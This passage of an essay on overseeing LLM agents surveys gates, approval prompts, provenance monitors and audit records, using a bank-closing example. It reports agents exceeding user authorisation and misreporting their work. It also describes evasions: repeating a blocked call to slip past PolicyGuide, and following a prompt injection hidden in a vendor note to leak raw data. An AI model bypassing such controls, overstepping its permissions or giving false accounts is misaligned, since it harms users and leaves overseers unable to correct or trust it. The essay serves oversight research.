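Soteria's rules cover only what appears in the record of tool calls, but many procedures also govern what the agent says. For example, a telecom company's support policy may require the agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and confirm that it worked. The agent may do all of this without changing any database.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) states the resulting limit as a theorem. A perfect verifier that can stop any action it sees can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure if and only if the verifier runs before every action that could be the first to depart from that procedure. A gate on database writes meets this condition only if every first departure is a write. If an agent tells a customer to reset a phone before the agent has diagnosed the fault, the first departure is a message, which the gate doesn't check.

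The PolicyGuide system turns a written policy into a graph of required steps. GPT-5.4 wrote the graphs, and the researchers checked them against the policies. After each customer message, a second language model follows the graph to the first step the conversation hasn't satisfied and sends the agent an instruction to do that step next. Facts and eligibility count only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer can't become eligible just by claiming to be.

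The tests used the same airline and store settings as Soteria's, plus a telecom company, and ran each task four times. The share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed all four times rose from 46% to 62% for the airline and from 19% to 61% for the telecom company, whose policy depends most on the order of steps. For the store, it rose from 60% to 61%, which could be due to chance.

An agent can complete a task without following the procedure, so two of the researchers wrote a separate checklist for the telecom tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs reached the right result and passed every checklist item that applied, compared with 17.5% without it and 13.1% with a checker that looked only at database writes. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt, with no second model to keep track, did much less to raise the share of tasks completed.

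These are large improvements over weak starting points, but PolicyGuide can't replace a gate. A language model judges whether each step has been satisfied, and Kang and colleagues describe these judgments as probabilistic. Simulated customers who tried to talk the agent into forbidden changes succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, down from 20% without protection. PolicyGuide intercepts only the first unauthorized write after each customer message, so an agent can make the change by ignoring the instruction and immediately repeating the call. The agent also proceeds if the second model fails to respond. The researchers chose this design to keep conversations moving, and they advise against relying on it as the only control for high-stakes actions.

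A bank could use both kinds of check, with a gate on `close_account` and a guide for the conversation around it. The gate could also check some duties that the agent would otherwise carry out in conversation. For example, the bank could display a fixed notice of the closing fees and have Ana confirm it with a button, instead of having the agent explain the fees in its own words. The banking app, not the agent, would then record `fees_accepted(Ana, A7)`, and `close_account` could require that fact as a precondition.

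## What people do when asked to approve or audit an action

When Ana presses a button to confirm the closing fees, the bank knows that she pressed it, but not that she read the notice. Similarly, an employee may approve a call that the gate has escalated without reading it. Approval is still a common safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in real use, and 15 of them ask a person to approve actions as they come up.

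### Plain approval prompts

The largest set of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People may reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they see a danger, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. Still, users evidently think more about plans than about single commands.

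Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that reviews the agent's commands, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

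Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, because the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic published these figures in August 2026 to justify making the classifier the default in its product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own code, and a bad command would not have harmed them. Developers whose own database was at risk might check more carefully, and boredom with somebody else's project could explain part of the decline over a session. Even so, the difference in motivation would have to be very large to turn 13.6% into a rate that a bank could rely on.

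The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, in an earlier test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A precondition such as `release_approved(A7)` avoids this mistake because the approval is either on record or not. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, but this only helps if they review more carefully than the testers did.

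Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever that script contains. Because people report failures but not the harm that a prompt prevented, these numbers can't be used to estimate how often approval works. Asking users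 to pay more attention would solve only part of the problem, because even a careful reader can't tell from an uninformative prompt what the command will do.

Many developers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits favorably, so actual review is probably less careful than reported.

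About 77% of respondents also said they look more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the risk is visible in the request. For example, a call to `merge_accounts` looks the same to an employee whether or not the account is frozen.

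### Rules that hand the decision back

People who tire of deciding case by case could write permission policies in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

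One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on actions that a language model had escalated. The third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
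| Approved every action | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Decided what a model escalated | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote standing rules | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would have stopped both of the actions that read such data and would not have blocked any useful work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They chose without knowing which actions would come up, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

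The comparison is limited because people in the third group saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, nothing real was at stake, and the difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show why they approved more. But they felt as much in control as the other groups did, so their sense of control didn't reflect their higher approval rate.

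"Ask" corresponds to the gate's verdict "escalate". If a bank escalates every request to close a frozen account, an employee makes the decision and may say yes, so escalating is less cautious than the bank may believe. If policy forbids closing the account, the gate should refuse the request without asking anyone.

### What more evidence changes

When a person has to decide whether to approve an action, it matters what the prompt contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool and recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the prompt shows where the file's contents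 came from.

The researchers' remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement of the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. Each part of that statement links to the recorded events behind it. They compared the screen with three simpler ones in a study in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

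| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked in the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts in any form. The added benefit of replacing the log with a ledger of linked evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the ledger.

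Even with the best screen, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests, although they expected to see some. Without added evidence, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests in this study, where half were unsafe, and 40% in Yan's study, where 7 of 18 were. In Anthropic's experiment, where each session contained a single dangerous command, they approved 86%. The requests differed too much for a strict comparison, but a bank's employees would also rarely see violations, as in Anthropic's experiment, so they would probably approve more than 24.2% of them.

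The ledger relies on a monitor that records tool calls and their effects without using the agent's own account of them. For each pending action, it returns one of three verdicts:

- *unknown*, if the record of where the data came from is incomplete
- *violation*, if the combined effect would break the user's policy
- *allowed*, otherwise

To trace data, the monitor stores the ancestry of every file. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, then

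L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where L(z) is the set of sources that z descends from. The new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to produce it, even if the agent copied only part of the data. Permitted totals also descend from raw rows, so the monitor has to consider how the agent derived the file as well as what it came from.

In a test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It also raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When a gate blocked both violations and unknowns, one agent carried out 6 unsafe effects in 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104. The monitor did much worse when its record of events had gaps, catching only 64% of the violations that spanned several steps.

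The state used in a precondition check can therefore include facts about history. The bank could require `not contains_raw_data(f)` before the agent sends file f, and a monitor of this kind would supply the value. But the reviewers in the study never saw the three verdicts. They judged the evidence on the screens themselves, so the results don't show how people respond when a program reports that a condition has failed.

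### Naming the condition that failed

No published study appears to have shown reviewers the named preconditions that an agent's call failed and measured whether they approve or reject the right calls. Producing that information is technically easy. *Explainable Planning* (2017) points out that the validator VAL already explains why an action's precondition does not hold, and the gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) returns a list of the policy questions that a call failed.

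*Bridging the Gap* (2020) reports the closest experiment with people, which used video games. A program explained why a move was impossible by naming the missing precondition, such as a switch the player had to turn on first. Nineteen of 20 graduate students found this more useful than a shorter message that only identified the failed move. In a second test, students played a box-pushing game and got an explanation whenever they broke a precondition. The 23 who read which precondition they had broken finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 who saw a picture highlighting the relevant part of the screen.

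Named conditions therefore seem to help people understand a rule they don't know. But the players wanted to satisfy the condition, and they found out at once if they were wrong. An employee at the bank has to judge somebody else's action and may never find out about a mistake.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge, after a web-browsing agent had finished, whether it had answered a question correctly. In the first of three studies, participants saw the agent's ordinary log of steps and often missed small errors. One task was to work out the savings from annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed the youth price.

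The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements, although the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The final study built the checklist into a new screen. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, and a red X if the evidence contradicted it. This closely resembles a list of preconditions marked true, unknown or false.

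| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with marked requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that showed check marks for the requirements an agent reported meeting. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. These estimates are rough because the sample was small. The researchers made the marks by hand from the agent's own log, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A gate that reads the system of record would make fewer such errors, but it would still show people a column of check marks, and the researchers suspect that the marks in their study contributed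 to the false confidence.

### A prompt for account A7

Suppose the hold register stops responding just before the agent closes Ana's account. Three conditions are true and one is unknown, so the gate escalates the call. A bare prompt would ask an employee to allow or deny `close_account(Ana, A7)`. A better one could look like this:

| Part of the prompt | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Customer's words | "Please close my old account, the one ending in A7" |
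| Pending action | Close account A7 permanently |
| Open question | Is A7 on hold? The hold register did not respond at 10:14. |
| Confirmed | Identity (passport service, 10:05), ownership (account register, 10:14), zero balance (accounts database, 10:14) |
| Earlier steps | The agent moved $2,140 from A7 to A9 at 10:11 |
| Not checked | Loan terms, court orders |
| Possible answers | There is a hold / There is no hold / I can't find out |

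The employee answers a question of fact, and the gate computes the verdict from the answer. Approving by habit is harder because the prompt doesn't contain the answer, and the employee has to ask the compliance department to find out. Someone could still press "There is no hold" without asking, so the bank might require the name of the person who confirmed it.

The customer's words come first so the employee can notice if the agent chose the wrong account. The open question comes before the confirmed conditions, which have no check marks. The line on what the gate has not checked is based on the same browsing-agent research, in which people valued a list of the agent's assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors.

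The prompt has no button for overriding a false condition. If the register shows a hold, the gate blocks the call and no prompt appears. An employee with authority to release the hold does so in the compliance department's system.

The answer "There is a hold" should also apply to more than this one call. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting an action from rejecting a whole approach. An agent may try another tool after a refusal, so the bank here wants to rule out closing A7 by any route.

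At the median speeds in the ledger study, 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes with linked evidence and 27 minutes with a bare description. The bank can spare that time only if the gate settles most calls without asking an employee. This would also keep employees from facing the long runs of routine prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught so little.

Nobody has tested this design. A bank could test it by copying Anthropic's method: mixing in a few requests for accounts it knows are on hold and counting how many its employees stop. The result would be a figure for the bank's own staff and mix of requests.

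### What an audit record should hold

An auditor later checks whether the gate and the employees decided correctly. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an organization must be able to establish who authorized an agent's act, what record makes it reviewable, who may question it, and what repair is still possible. A log entry that reads "close_account: allowed" is evidence for almost none of this.

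Besides the value of each condition and the verdict, a useful record gives the source of each value and how recent that source was. Suppose the agent closed A7 on Tuesday at 10:14, under version 12 of the rules:

| Condition | Value | Source | State of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `identity_verified(Ana)` | true | passport service | Tuesday 10:05 |
| `owns(Ana, A7)` | true | account register | Tuesday 10:14 |
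| `balance_zero(A7)` | true | accounts database | Tuesday 10:14 |
| `on_hold(A7)` | false | copy of the hold register | Monday 18:00 |
| Verdict | allowed | gate | Tuesday 10:14 |

If the compliance department placed a hold on Monday at 19:30, the auditor can see that the gate applied the rule correctly, but to a copy of the register made an hour and a half before the hold. Without the last column, the entry would show only that the gate had found no hold, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the fault lay with the agent, the rule or the register.

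When a person was involved, the record should also contain their name, their answer, the exact screen they saw and how long they looked at it. A hundred two-second approvals in a row are a good reason to talk to the reviewer, though a single one doesn't prove carelessness. For actions the bank may need to reverse, the record should include the information needed to reverse them, such as where the money went.

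The record has to come from the gate or the tools, because the agent's own report is unreliable. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of an inexpensive agent's failures on simulated airline tasks left the database in a wrong state without any error from the tool, and the agent's account of its work did not reveal these failures either. In the file reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account in 11%.

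Zhong and colleagues therefore put the record in the file system. Their system, YoloFS, logs every change in an append-only journal and records whether each sensitive access was blocked, allowed by the user or denied by the user. It also holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed their combined effect, and the agent cannot make them final itself. A bank could handle some database changes this way, so that an employee reviews a finished task once instead of approving each step. This would not work for a payment to another bank, which is hard to reverse once sent.

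### Rules that nobody wrote

Even a record with all of these details can't reveal a missing precondition. If nobody turned the terms of Ana's loan into a rule, the record of the closing looks the same as the record of a closing the bank wanted. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based gate for agents' tools, acknowledges that its rules form a policy a program can run but don't prove that the policy is complete.

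To find the missing rule, the auditor has to look beyond a record in which every check passed, and people are poor at this. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants submitted the faulty code in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, people readily found the problem. In the experiments on formal rules, participants also mostly approved rules that were missing a constraint.

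The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of a good review than their confidence. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks in which they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

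An auditor should therefore begin with the customer's file and ask whether the bank should have closed the account, before looking at the gate's verdict. Reading records at random would still take a long time. Suppose one closing in 1,000 breaks an unwritten rule, and an auditor recognizes 39% of such cases, the rate at which participants fixed the hidden errors. The chance of finding at least one in 100 random records is

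1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.39)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4%

and the auditor would have to read almost 1,800 records for an even chance. Complaints, reopened accounts and customers with loans or joint owners are better places to start.
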